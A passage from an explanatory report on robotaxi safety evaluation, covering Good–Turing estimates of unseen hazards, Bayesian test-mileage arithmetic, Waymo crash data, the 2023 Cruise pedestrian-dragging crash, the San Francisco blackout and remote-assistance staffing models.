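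Koopman calls this limit the heavy tail ceiling. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that, as a result, finding enough of the unknown hazards may cost more than any company can afford, even when all the evidence about known hazards suggests that the car is ready.

The ceiling depends on how much each fix covers. If every fix in the rare-type world also dealt with 999 related types, the 100,000 types would behave like 100 groups, each occurring once per 100,000 miles, and the two worlds would be identical. This is the statistical form of Ed Olson's argument for vehicles that reason about the unfamiliar. It also explains why Waymo's failure to generalise from one lane closure to another matters more than the number of closures. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a summary of Koopman's position paper, accepts that generalising from road data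 to whole classes of unusual situation will help, but argues that a vehicle also needs to detect when something has surprised it.

### The Good–Turing estimate

Engineers cannot calculate the unseen rate directly because the rates $r_i$ are unknown, but they can estimate it from the number of types that have appeared exactly once. This method is called Good-Turing estimation, after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Ecologists use related methods to estimate how many species they have missed.

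The probability that type $i$ appears exactly once in $N$ miles is $r_i N e^{-r_i N}$. Adding this up over all types gives the expected number of types seen once, $f_1$:

$$E[f_1] = \sum_i r_i N e^{-r_i N} = N \times U(N)$$

Dividing the number of types seen once by the miles driven therefore gives an estimate of the unseen rate per mile. Dividing it by the number of surprises, $n$, gives the probability that the next surprise will be of a new type:

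$$\text{share of new types} \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Suppose a team has logged 2,000 surprises, and 240 of them are of types that appear only once in the log. The estimate is 240 ÷ 2,000, so about 12% of the next surprises will be of types the team has never seen. If the log covers a million miles, the cars will meet a new type about once every 4,200 miles.

The same calculation separates Koopman's two worlds, and a team can do it without knowing which world it is in. After 1,000 surprises, the team with 100 common types will almost certainly have no types that it has seen only once, so its estimate will be close to zero. The team with 100,000 rare types will have seen about 990 types only once, so its estimate will be about 99%.

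Good–Turing is reasonably precise with a log of this size. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimator's mean squared error is at most about $0.618/n$ for a log of $n$ surprises. With 2,000 surprises, the typical error is no more than 1.8 percentage points, so the true figure might be 10% or 14% instead of 12%, but it is very unlikely to be 25%.

The log has to include repeats of types the team has already fixed. If engineers stop recording flooded roads once the software can handle them, floods will appear in the log only once. If they do this for every type, the estimate will be 100%, however few types remain unseen.

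The answer also depends on how finely the team divides its types. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) adapts Good–Turing to machine learning and shows this with data from motion sensors that people wore during activities such as walking and sitting. When activity alone defined the type, two people's recordings contained 14 types. Adding the tilt of the sensor raised the number to 44, and adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78. The same recordings then had fewer examples of each type, and the share with too few examples went up.

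A robotaxi team could similarly lower its estimate by logging "object in road" instead of listing mattresses, ladders and loose wheels separately. The rule proposed for sorting edge cases, to describe each one as broadly as the right response allows, limits this manipulation. The team should settle on its list of types before it counts, or have outsiders sort the log.

Pal and colleagues also extend the method to types seen fewer than a chosen number of times, since one example may be too few to learn from. When they divided the sensor data finely and required at least five examples of each type, about 95% of the probability lay in types with too few. They found the same in the records of 275 hospital admissions and take the match as evidence that the method works across fields. It may well do so, but the match is weak evidence because the researchers chose how finely to divide each dataset.

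Their formula for accuracy is useful for road testing. It splits a system's overall accuracy into its accuracy on well-supported types and on the rest, each weighted by how often they occur. Suppose the car in the earlier example mishandles 0.1% of surprises of types it has met before and 10% of new ones:

$$0.88 \times 0.1\% + 0.12 \times 10\% \approx 1.3\%$$

New types make up 12% of the surprises but cause 93% of the mistakes, so improving the car's response to familiar types would barely reduce the total.

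The Good–Turing estimate gives a pedestrian in a strange hat the same weight as a bridge collapse. Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each type of surprise by its consequences, but a team cannot know the consequences of types it has not seen. At best, it can log surprises that nearly caused an injury separately from those that did not.

### Updates, new cities and shared events

The rule of three and Good–Turing share two assumptions. Conditions stay the same, and events are independent of one another. Robotaxi fleets break both.

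A software update may introduce a new fault, as Waymo's August 2025 release did with school buses, and miles driven on older software cannot reveal it. Chambers argues that changing any line of code or neural network parameter invalidates a claim based on safe operating hours. Koopman, Kane and Black would reset the count of test miles to zero after every fix if road testing were the only evidence, but would keep some of the miles if engineering analysis justified it. Their position is more reasonable, because a change to the map display should not erase a record of avoiding cyclists. But the company has to supply the analysis, which is difficult when engineers have retrained the whole neural network.

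New cities are a particular problem for Good–Turing, because an estimate based on a Phoenix log covers only the new types that the cars will meet in Phoenix. Some types that never appeared in that log may be common in San Francisco, so the share of new ones there could be much higher than 12%. The team should start a separate log for San Francisco.

A team can quickly check whether the estimate still holds by comparing it with the surprises that follow, which few other measures of unseen risk allow. If the team estimated that 12% of surprises would be new and 30 of the next 100 are, conditions have changed or the team has changed how it sorts events.

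Surprises are not independent when one cause affects many cars. Koopman, Kane and Black list clock changes, blizzards, wildfires, Halloween costumes and coordinated cyberattacks. Such events can make the Good–Turing estimate too low. If a power cut adds 500 reports of dark traffic lights to the log of 2,000 surprises, the estimate drops from 12% to 9.6%, although the team has learned nothing about other hazards. Counting the power cut as one event avoids this.

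Shared events also mean that a large fleet cannot make up for a short testing period. A thousand cars could drive a million miles in one week of September and encounter no snow or Halloween costumes. For hazards that depend on season or region, the number of winters and cities the testing covers matters more than the number of miles.

The calculations are still useful despite these problems. Strigini argues for checking whether a claim would hold if nothing changed, because a company that cannot support its claim even under those ideal conditions has certainly overstated it.

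### Conservative Bayesian inference

The rule of three uses no information about a car except its mileage. Strigini considers this unrealistic, because nobody would build an autonomous car without precautions that justify some confidence before it drives. Bayesian inference includes that earlier confidence by starting with a probability for each possible death rate. It then raises the probability of rates that fit the driving record and lowers that of the others.

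The starting probabilities are hard to choose. Engineers may be able to defend a statement such as "we are 90% sure that this car is at least ten times as safe as a human driver", but not a probability curve covering every possible rate. An analyst who fills in the rest of the curve for convenience may add optimism that nobody intended.

Conservative Bayesian inference starts only from a claim that the engineers can defend. They have confidence $\theta$ that the death rate is at most $\varepsilon$, which is lower than the highest acceptable rate, $p$. Many prior distributions fit this claim, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence, after $N$ miles without a death, that the rate is at most $p$.

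That curve has two points. If the engineers are right, the worst case is that the rate is exactly $\varepsilon$, because any lower rate would fit a clean record better. If they are wrong, the worst case is a rate just above $p$, which is unacceptable but low enough to leave the record clean for a long time. The confidence that the rate is acceptable is then at least:

$$\frac{\theta\, e^{-\varepsilon N}}{\theta\, e^{-\varepsilon N} + (1-\theta)\, e^{-pN}}$$

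If $p$ is the human rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles and $\varepsilon$ is a tenth of that, the distance needed for 95% confidence depends heavily on $\theta$.

| Confidence before driving ($\theta$) | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 519 million |
| 50% | 297 million |
| 90% | 75 million |

Strong earlier evidence can cut the required test distance to about a quarter of the rule of three's 272 million miles, while weak evidence increases it. Sceptical engineers need more than 272 million miles because they start out thinking the car is probably unsafe.

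A small amount of driving adds very little confidence. If the engineers start out 90% confident, ten million miles without a death raise their confidence only to 90.9%. Strigini and Bev Littlewood reached a similar conclusion about airliners in 1993. To claim an accident probability of one in a billion per flight hour, a manufacturer has to rely almost entirely on evidence from before the test flights, because there are far too few flights to change the estimate.

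The method is useful mainly because it shows how much of a safety claim rests on driving and how much on earlier belief. A company that starts with 95% confidence has met the target before its car drives a mile, so a reviewer should examine where the 95% came from. Scenario tests, track tests, the quality of the engineering and the company's record of past predictions can all support it. But if the company was 90% sure that each of its last 20 safety fixes would work and six of them failed, the reviewer should give less weight to its next 90% estimate.

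Conservative Bayesian inference still assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Strigini says that later work has extended the reasoning to changes in the car or its use, but that strong claims remain hard to prove.

### What robotaxi crash data can settle

Waymo publishes the largest of the robotaxi records discussed here. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The total at the end of March was just over 220 million, according to Waymo (2026), so the fleet was adding about four million miles a week.

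The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. The published figures imply that Waymo had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. The underlying average is uncertain with so few crashes, but its 95% confidence interval is only 0.6 to 8.8. Even at the upper end, Waymo would have about 85% fewer such crashes than human drivers.

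Waymo raised the human rate for injury crashes because NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of them. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. Outsiders can check the crash counts because companies have to report the crashes to NHTSA.

Waymo takes human crash rates from the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. This is less exact than the comparison on identical routes that Quartz (2026) describes, and it does not adjust for the time of day. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the data do not show how Waymo compares with an attentive, sober driver. The count leaves out any crash in which nothing touched the Waymo, such as one between two drivers who swerved to avoid it.

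Results for single cities are weaker. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in three of them, but the rule of three shows that the evidence for this claim is stronger in some of those cities than in others.

| City | Miles driven | Serious crashes expected from human drivers | Upper limit on Waymo's rate, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
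| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The limit is far below the human rate in Los Angeles but above it in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of the same clean record.

The reductions also vary by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of its injury crashes, and the figures do not show how often the Waymo was the car in front. For head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, the data show no statistically significant difference from human drivers.

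Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to compare deaths, and it does not report them separately. Its 271.3 million miles are almost exactly the distance that the rule of three requires at the 2025 national rate, but that distance is enough only if nobody has died. Waymo also uses two-sided confidence intervals, which leave a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end instead of 5%. This raises the 3 in the rule to 3.7 and the required distance to about 335 million miles.

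The national death rate is also the wrong benchmark for a fleet. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, although each driver has crashed after 100. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and then hits a human driver has one crash in 100 miles, so it would look twice as dangerous if compared with the rate per 200. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles, rather than crashes, for both robotaxis and human drivers. RAND's calculation uses deaths per mile driven by everyone, so it is stricter on a small fleet than it appears.

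The 271.3 million miles combine many software releases. If a release stays in service for one week and four million miles, a week without an injury crash would show only that its injury crash rate is below 0.75 per million miles. That is low enough to show that the release causes fewer injuries than human drivers do, but showing the same for serious injuries would take about three and a half weeks, and for deaths more than a year. The combined record is good evidence about Waymo's development process over several years, but much weaker evidence about its latest release.

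Waymo's crash record is also weak evidence about places and conditions it does not cover. None of the five areas gets much snow, and the human benchmark excludes freeways, where Waymo had driven few miles before it suspended service. The crash data do not include a log of surprises by type, so outsiders cannot use Good–Turing to estimate how often the cars still meet something new.

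## Preparing for cases that no test covered

Because of the heavy tail, robotaxis will keep encountering nearly unpredictable cases. A team cannot test for each one, but it can test how a vehicle behaves when its software cannot interpret a scene. In a good response, the system detects that something is unfamiliar, reduces the risk, reaches a stable state, contacts a person for help and then recovers.

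### Noticing that something is unfamiliar

Neural networks are poor at signalling that they do not recognise something. A network that labels images usually turns its raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If class $i$ has a score of $z_i$, its probability is:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

These probabilities add up to 1, whatever is in the picture. Suppose a network trained only on trucks, cars and pedestrians receives a picture of an elephant, and its scores for the three classes are 6, 2 and 1. The network then gives "truck" a probability of 97.6%, which engineers call overconfidence. That figure means only that the elephant resembles a truck more than it resembles a car or a pedestrian, but the rest of the software may treat it as near certainty.

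Out-of-distribution detection is the attempt to catch such inputs. The common methods all have gaps.

| Method | How it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | Flags an input if the highest probability is low | The elephant scores 97.6% |
| Distance from the training data | Compares the network's internal description of the input with those of its training examples | Each part of the scene may be familiar, as with the road worker's stop sign |
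| Several networks | Flags an input if separately trained networks disagree | Networks trained on the same data may make the same mistake |
| Occupied space | Uses lidar or radar to detect that something is in the way, without identifying it | It cannot tell a harmless object from a person |

Koopman considers the problem of getting a robotaxi to recognise when it needs help far from solved, because machine learning tends to be overconfident about edge cases.

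To test how well a detector recognises unfamiliar objects, engineers can leave some types of object out of the training data and count how many of them the detector flags. The result depends on which types they leave out, since an elephant is easier to flag than a person in unusual clothing. They also have to count false alarms. If a car passes one scene every ten seconds and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, it raises 3.6 false alarms an hour. If only one scene in 10,000 is truly unfamiliar, there will be about 100 false alarms for each correct one, even if the detector catches every unfamiliar scene. Raising the threshold for flagging a scene reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more unfamiliar scenes.

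### Reducing the risk

A car can slow down before its software has identified what is ahead. Slowing from 30 to 20 mph cuts the braking distance by more than half and gives the sensors more time. Koopman describes human drivers doing the same when something does not feel right. The method fails when slowing is itself dangerous, as it can be in fast traffic.

A company can also reduce risk across its fleet, as Waymo did when it narrowed its ODD after the flood incident in April 2026. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* describes how Waymo later tracked a storm in advance, cut the number of cars on the road and paused the service at around 11 a.m. One car still blocked a flooded intersection in San Francisco, and another broke down elsewhere in the city. Running fewer cars probably limited how many got stuck, but the pause came too late for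 those two.

### Reaching a minimal risk condition

If slowing down is not enough, the system seeks a minimal risk condition, a stable state in which the vehicle has usually stopped. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the name is misleading. The industry definition requires a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, but not necessarily to the lowest possible level.

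Where the car should stop depends on the road and on what has failed. Stopping in the lane relies least on the sensors and may be best after a collision on a slow street, but it is dangerous on an expressway. Pulling over clears the lane, but the car has to move, which is safe only if the system can detect what is beside, behind and underneath it. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Edward Markey that if no remote specialist answers, its truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. This assumes that the truck can get off the road unaided in the same situation that triggered the request for help.

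A safety stop that is reasonable for one car on a side street can be a poor choice for a hundred cars at once. On 31 March 2026, such stops became a hazard in Wuhan, China. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that the outage affected at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis. According to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), a suspected system failure triggered the stops, and passengers got out among moving traffic. Some were stranded on an expressway, and there were minor collisions, though police said nobody was injured.

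### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car with no passengers was waiting at a red light in San Francisco. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. A human-driven Nissan was waiting in the next lane. The light turned green, and a pedestrian began to cross the far side of the intersection against the signal. Koopman used two reports commissioned by Cruise to reconstruct what happened next. One was by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, and the other was a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

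| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | The pedestrian crosses the robotaxi's lane while the robotaxi accelerates from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | The robotaxi's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian are consistent with a collision, but its software does not consider one |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks the pedestrian, who stops in the Nissan's lane |
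| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | The pedestrian enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi sends steering and braking commands |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over them |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
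| 5.8 | It detects that a wheel is slipping and begins to slow |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet |

The pedestrian survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

The robotaxi had lost track of the pedestrian and braked, as designed, because its sensors showed that something was occupying the road. But the collision detector then classified the crash as a side impact, and the car began pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition. Without the wheel slip, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so the crash is an example of the functional insufficiencies that SOTIF covers.

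### What was hard to predict and what was not

Few teams would have listed the full sequence, in which a car hits a pedestrian, throws them into the next lane and leaves them trapped under a second car. Cruise staff called the idea of tracking the pedestrian through that sequence "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical".

The earlier events were much less strange. A pedestrian in a crosswalk is among the most foreseeable cases, and California law requires drivers approaching one to take due care and slow down. The robotaxi more than doubled its speed because it predicted the pedestrian would be out of the way in time. A nearby collision between two other road users is also an ordinary event.

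Whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting the pedestrian depends on which event would have prompted it to brake. Exponent found that braking as soon as the pedestrian entered the lane would have prevented any contact, but no human could have done that in 0.78 seconds. The simpler reference driver in UN Regulation 157 takes 1.15 seconds just to begin braking. If that driver had reacted to the Nissan's collision, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi hit the pedestrian, it would have needed about 15 metres to stop and had more than 20.

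The dragging was the easiest part of the crash to prevent. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. The car only needed a general rule to stay still after hitting anything that could be a person until someone had checked. Engineers could have written and tested that rule without foreseeing the Nissan's part in the crash. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for their confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely.

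A drawback of the rule is that stopped robotaxis block traffic. Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded cars may have encouraged Cruise to design its vehicles to clear the lane quickly. The rule also needs exceptions, for example if the car is on fire, but none applied on this street.

A Waymo hit a child at low speed in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and NTSB investigators report that it stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote agent called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. However, Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that its system is designed to pull over after a collision "with or without" confirmation from a person. Testers should therefore establish what the car checks before it moves after a crash.

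### Recovering from an incident

Recovery includes rescuing anyone hurt, clearing the road and preventing a repeat. Cruise did this badly. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors did. Staff first classified the crash as minor, although people at the remote assistance centre had seen and heard the collision. More than six hours passed before the company's crisis team received a message clearly stating that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath.

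Cruise kept the rest of its fleet running, and its chief executive called the crash an "extremely rare" edge case. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California's DMV, which said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. On 2 November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. The chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24% of its workforce. Koopman argues that Cruise had to shut down its service mainly because it failed to disclose the dragging.

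Koopman also warns that both commissioned reports probably present events as favourably to Cruise as possible. That makes their unfavourable findings about the car's behaviour more credible.

### Four conditions for remote assistance

Remote assistance provides the human judgement that the software lacks. At most companies, the assistants send the car guidance but cannot steer it. Tesla's staff, however, can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

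Koopman sets out four conditions for this arrangement to be safe:

1. **The car has to ask when it needs help.** The Cruise robotaxi moved off without asking. Waymo's cars also send requests in ambiguous situations where they could confidently proceed. This helps against overconfidence, but only if the software recognises the situation as ambiguous.
2. **The assistant has to understand the scene.** A live picture may not be enough. The assistant may need to see whether a person lying on the road was hit or tripped, or whether the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back.
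3. **The assistant needs enough time and control to solve the problem.** Understanding a complex scene may take tens of seconds. An assistant who has worked out what to do may still have no means of moving the car.
4. **Assistants must rarely make dangerous mistakes.** The car often cannot detect them, as when an agent's wrong answer sent a Waymo past a stopped school bus in Austin.

Every company that replied to Markey said its cars would ignore dangerous advice. The Austin incident is good evidence against relying on that safeguard. When a car's software requests advice because its own assessment is uncertain, it has little basis for rejecting the advice it receives.

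Markey's office also criticises delays in the connection. Waymo's letter gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines. The 100-millisecond difference could matter for remote driving, but it is small compared with the time an assistant needs to understand a scene. The frequency of requests for help is more important, and all seven companies refused to disclose it.

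### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but some also asked remote assistance to confirm it was safe to proceed, and waited for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company adopted these checks during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

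For several hours, the cars had no notable trouble. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that at about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stood still at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, and more than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. The total includes stops for ordinary traffic, and many cars must have stopped more than once, although the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes it as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

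Even so, the stops did harm. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Other Waymos obstructed fire crews, including those going to the substation, and one city transit vehicle lost 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, because the suspension did not clear the cars that were already stuck.

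In Fortune (2025), Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" and said it did not appear to be a software failure in the cars. This is mostly right, although making a car wait for confirmation was a design decision. The company also had an earlier warning. During an emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without getting an effective response.

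Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, and it can mark a region as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests. Both changes should help in the next power cut. An earthquake would cause a surge of different requests, so an alert based on total requests would be more useful.

### How many assistants a fleet needs

Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, and each needs one minute of help an hour. That makes 1,000 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep about 17 assistants busy at any moment:

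$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 1}{60} \approx 16.7$$

If a blackout makes each car ask every five minutes, it needs 12 minutes of help an hour, and the company needs 200 assistants.

These are averages, and requests do not arrive evenly. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, uses the Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan their staffing. If $A$ is the average number of assistants at work and $N$ is the number on duty, the probability that a request has to wait is:

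$$P_C = \frac{\dfrac{A^N}{N!}\cdot\dfrac{N}{N-A}}{\displaystyle\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\frac{A^i}{i!} + \dfrac{A^N}{N!}\cdot\dfrac{N}{N-A}}$$

For the 1,000 cars on a normal day, $A$ is 16.7.

| Assistants on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait over all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 91% | 2.7 minutes |
| 20 | 34% | 6 seconds |
| 25 | 4% | Less than a second |

A company with 25 assistants would therefore give excellent service until the blackout. After that, the staff could answer only 25 requests a minute. If each car drives for four minutes between receiving an answer and asking again, more than 800 of the 1,000 cars would have stopped within the first ten minutes, and the queue would grow until about 900 were standing still. Each car would then wait about 35 minutes for one minute of help.

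The detector described earlier, which raises 3.6 false alarms an hour, would also overwhelm this team. If each alarm took a minute to answer, the false alarms alone would occupy 60 assistants. Engineers therefore have to consider how many people are on duty when they choose the detector's threshold.

Waymo told Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. If all 829 cars in the blackout area had been there at once and each had asked for a minute of help every five minutes, Waymo would have needed about 166 agents for them. The real request rate is not public, so this estimate shows only how quickly a surge could exceed the normal staff.

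Erlang C assumes that requests are independent, but in a blackout they are not. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, model requests that arrive in large batches. They compare the queue to the water behind a dam, which rises suddenly when a batch arrives and then drains. They conclude that remote support is substantially more efficient than a safety driver in every car, but the batches they had in mind arise when one car sends requests to several people about its possible futures. A city-wide failure can produce a much larger batch.

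Goodall estimates that about 19,000 remote operators could support every American car if all of them drove themselves and each needed five minutes of help once per 397 hours. But Boston alone would need 147,000 operators if an emergency left every car on its roads in need of one at the same moment.

No company will keep that many people on standby, so it has to reduce the number of requests. It can use one answer for every car at the same intersection, or take cars off the road before the queue builds up. The order of answers also matters, because an answer doesn't help a car that is still blocked by another. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, notes that some robotaxis in the blackout were blocking others.

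### Testing the response

In fault injection, engineers deliberately break part of a system and record how the rest responds. In a self-driving car, they might freeze a camera's picture, delay the lidar data, shift the map by two metres or cut the phone connection halfway through a request for help. They can begin in simulation and repeat the most dangerous faults on a closed track. For each one, they should measure how long the system takes to detect the fault, how far the car travels in that time and where it stops.

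To test for a repeat of the Cruise crash, engineers can place a soft dummy under the front of a stationary car and make the collision detector report a side impact. The car fails if it moves before a person has checked. A mapping error also contributed to the Cruise car pulling over, so the engineers should repeat the test with a faulty map.

Testers can blind sensors with mud, spray or a bright lamp. Partial blinding is the harder test because a half-covered camera still sends a sharp picture of half the road, which makes the fault harder to detect than a complete failure. Tests should also include the areas that the sensors can never see. In the Cruise crash, the robotaxi's own body hid much of the pedestrian from its lidar just before the impact.

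Testers can invent objects to check whether a car responds sensibly to something it cannot identify. Using Czarnecki's guidewords, such as "oversize" and "unusual", they might devise a three-metre foam chair that slides across the road. The car passes if it slows, keeps clear and asks for help when it cannot get past, even if it does not recognise the chair. The tests also need to include unfamiliar but harmless objects, such as a drifting plastic bag, to count how often the car stops unnecessarily.

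The developers must not train the system on these objects before the test. If a car handles 300 different objects without failing, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 1%, but only for the kind of object that testers invent.

Teams should test the five steps together as well as separately. If each step works 95% of the time and failures are independent, all five work only 77% of the time ($0.95^5$). Failures may also share a cause. When the Cruise robotaxi lost track of the pedestrian, that error affected both its choice of a safe state and its decision not to wait for help.

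A surge drill tests the people as well as the cars. SFMTA wants companies to try out their emergency plans with public agencies in tabletop exercises and, if an agency asks, on the road. A company could also send its remote staff many simulated requests at once, without warning, and time their responses. It should make test calls to its hotline at the same time, because new rules described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* require companies to respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds.

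The drill should also time the decision to suspend the service. Waymo took about 55 minutes to make that decision after requests surged, while most of the fleet in the staffing example would have stopped within ten. Some drills should cut the connection completely, so that staff have to notice that requests have stopped arriving. Engineers can then simulate the same failure across the whole fleet, map where each car would stop, and count those left on an expressway or in front of a fire station.

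## Deciding whether to deploy and what to watch afterwards

After a company has tested the foreseeable cases, written policies for the disputed ones and rehearsed its response to surprises, it still has to decide whether its cars may carry passengers. It cannot average the results into one score, because a car that drives past stopped school buses is unfit for streets where children board them, however well the remote staff perform in a drill. Each category needs its own minimum standard, and the company also has to estimate the total risk.

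The team whose log showed 2,000 surprises in a million miles, with about 12% of future ones likely to be new types, could begin like this. If the car mishandles 10% of the new ones, and 1% of those mistakes injure someone, the result is:

$$2{,}000 \times 0.12 \times 0.10 \times 0.01 = 0.24 \text{ injuries per million miles}$$

That is far below the 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's figures for human drivers. But only the first two numbers come from driving. The 10% comes from tests with invented objects, and the 1% is little more than a guess, because nobody knows what the new surprises will be. If the true figures are 20% and 10% instead, the estimate rises to 4.8, which is worse than human drivers. The decision therefore depends heavily on the 1% figure, which the team knows least about.

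### The safety case

A safety case sets out the company's reasoning so that other people can check it. It consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. One claim might be that the car stays stopped for a school bus until the bus retracts its stop arm. The evidence might be 300 test runs without a failure, which puts the failure rate below about 1%. The company then has to argue that those runs resemble the encounters the car will have on the road, and that 1% is low enough. A reviewer who accepts the test results may still disagree with either point.

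UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, first appeared in 2020. It lists the topics a safety case must address and calls for independent assessment, but sets no pass mark. ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification from 2025, gives guidance on the design and testing work that produces the safety evidence for Level 3 and 4 vehicles.

The three categories support different claims.

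| Category | Evidence possible before deployment | Claim it supports | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable | Scenario and regression tests with pass criteria; coverage of a dated hazard list | This release handles the listed cases at least as well as a careful driver | Missing cases, untested combinations, errors in the simulator |
| Judgement-defying | Ranked rules, ratings or panel votes; consistency tests | The car follows a written policy that the company can defend | Whether the policy is right, and whether courts and the public will accept it |
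| Nearly unpredictable | Fault injection, invented objects, surge drills, a Good–Turing estimate | The car usually reaches a safe state when something is unfamiliar, and new types are rarer than a stated rate | What the surprises will be and how much harm they will do |

The company that wants to deploy usually writes the safety case, so it may only gather support for a decision it has already made. A British military aircraft, the Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that work on its safety case had suffered because people widely assumed the aircraft was safe after decades of flying. A company can guard against this by stating what result would disprove each claim in the safety case, then continuing to look for it after release.

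### Releasing in stages

Some evidence can come only from real traffic, so companies expand in stages to learn about the risk while few people face it. They may begin with a safety driver in the car, then run a few cars without one in a small area, and later add public passengers, night driving, rain, freeways and other cities.

The rule of three shows why the steps should be small. If a company has driven $n$ miles without a serious event and the next stage covers $m$ miles, the expected number of such events could still be as high as:

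$$\frac{3m}{n}$$

A company that has driven 100,000 miles without a serious event could expect up to six such events if it drives another 200,000. If it drives another ten million instead, the limit is 300. A promise to stop at the first serious event helps only if staff recognise the event quickly, because a fleet that drives four million miles a week covers about 570,000 miles during a one-day review.

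Each stage should preferably change only one condition. If a company adds rain and freeways at the same time and incidents increase, it will struggle to tell which one caused the increase.

Safety drivers protect the public only while they pay attention. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, and the NTSB found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. When a safety driver takes over, nobody sees what the car would have done next, so engineers have to simulate it. A company also learns little about remote assistance while safety drivers are in its cars, because they can deal with most problems themselves.

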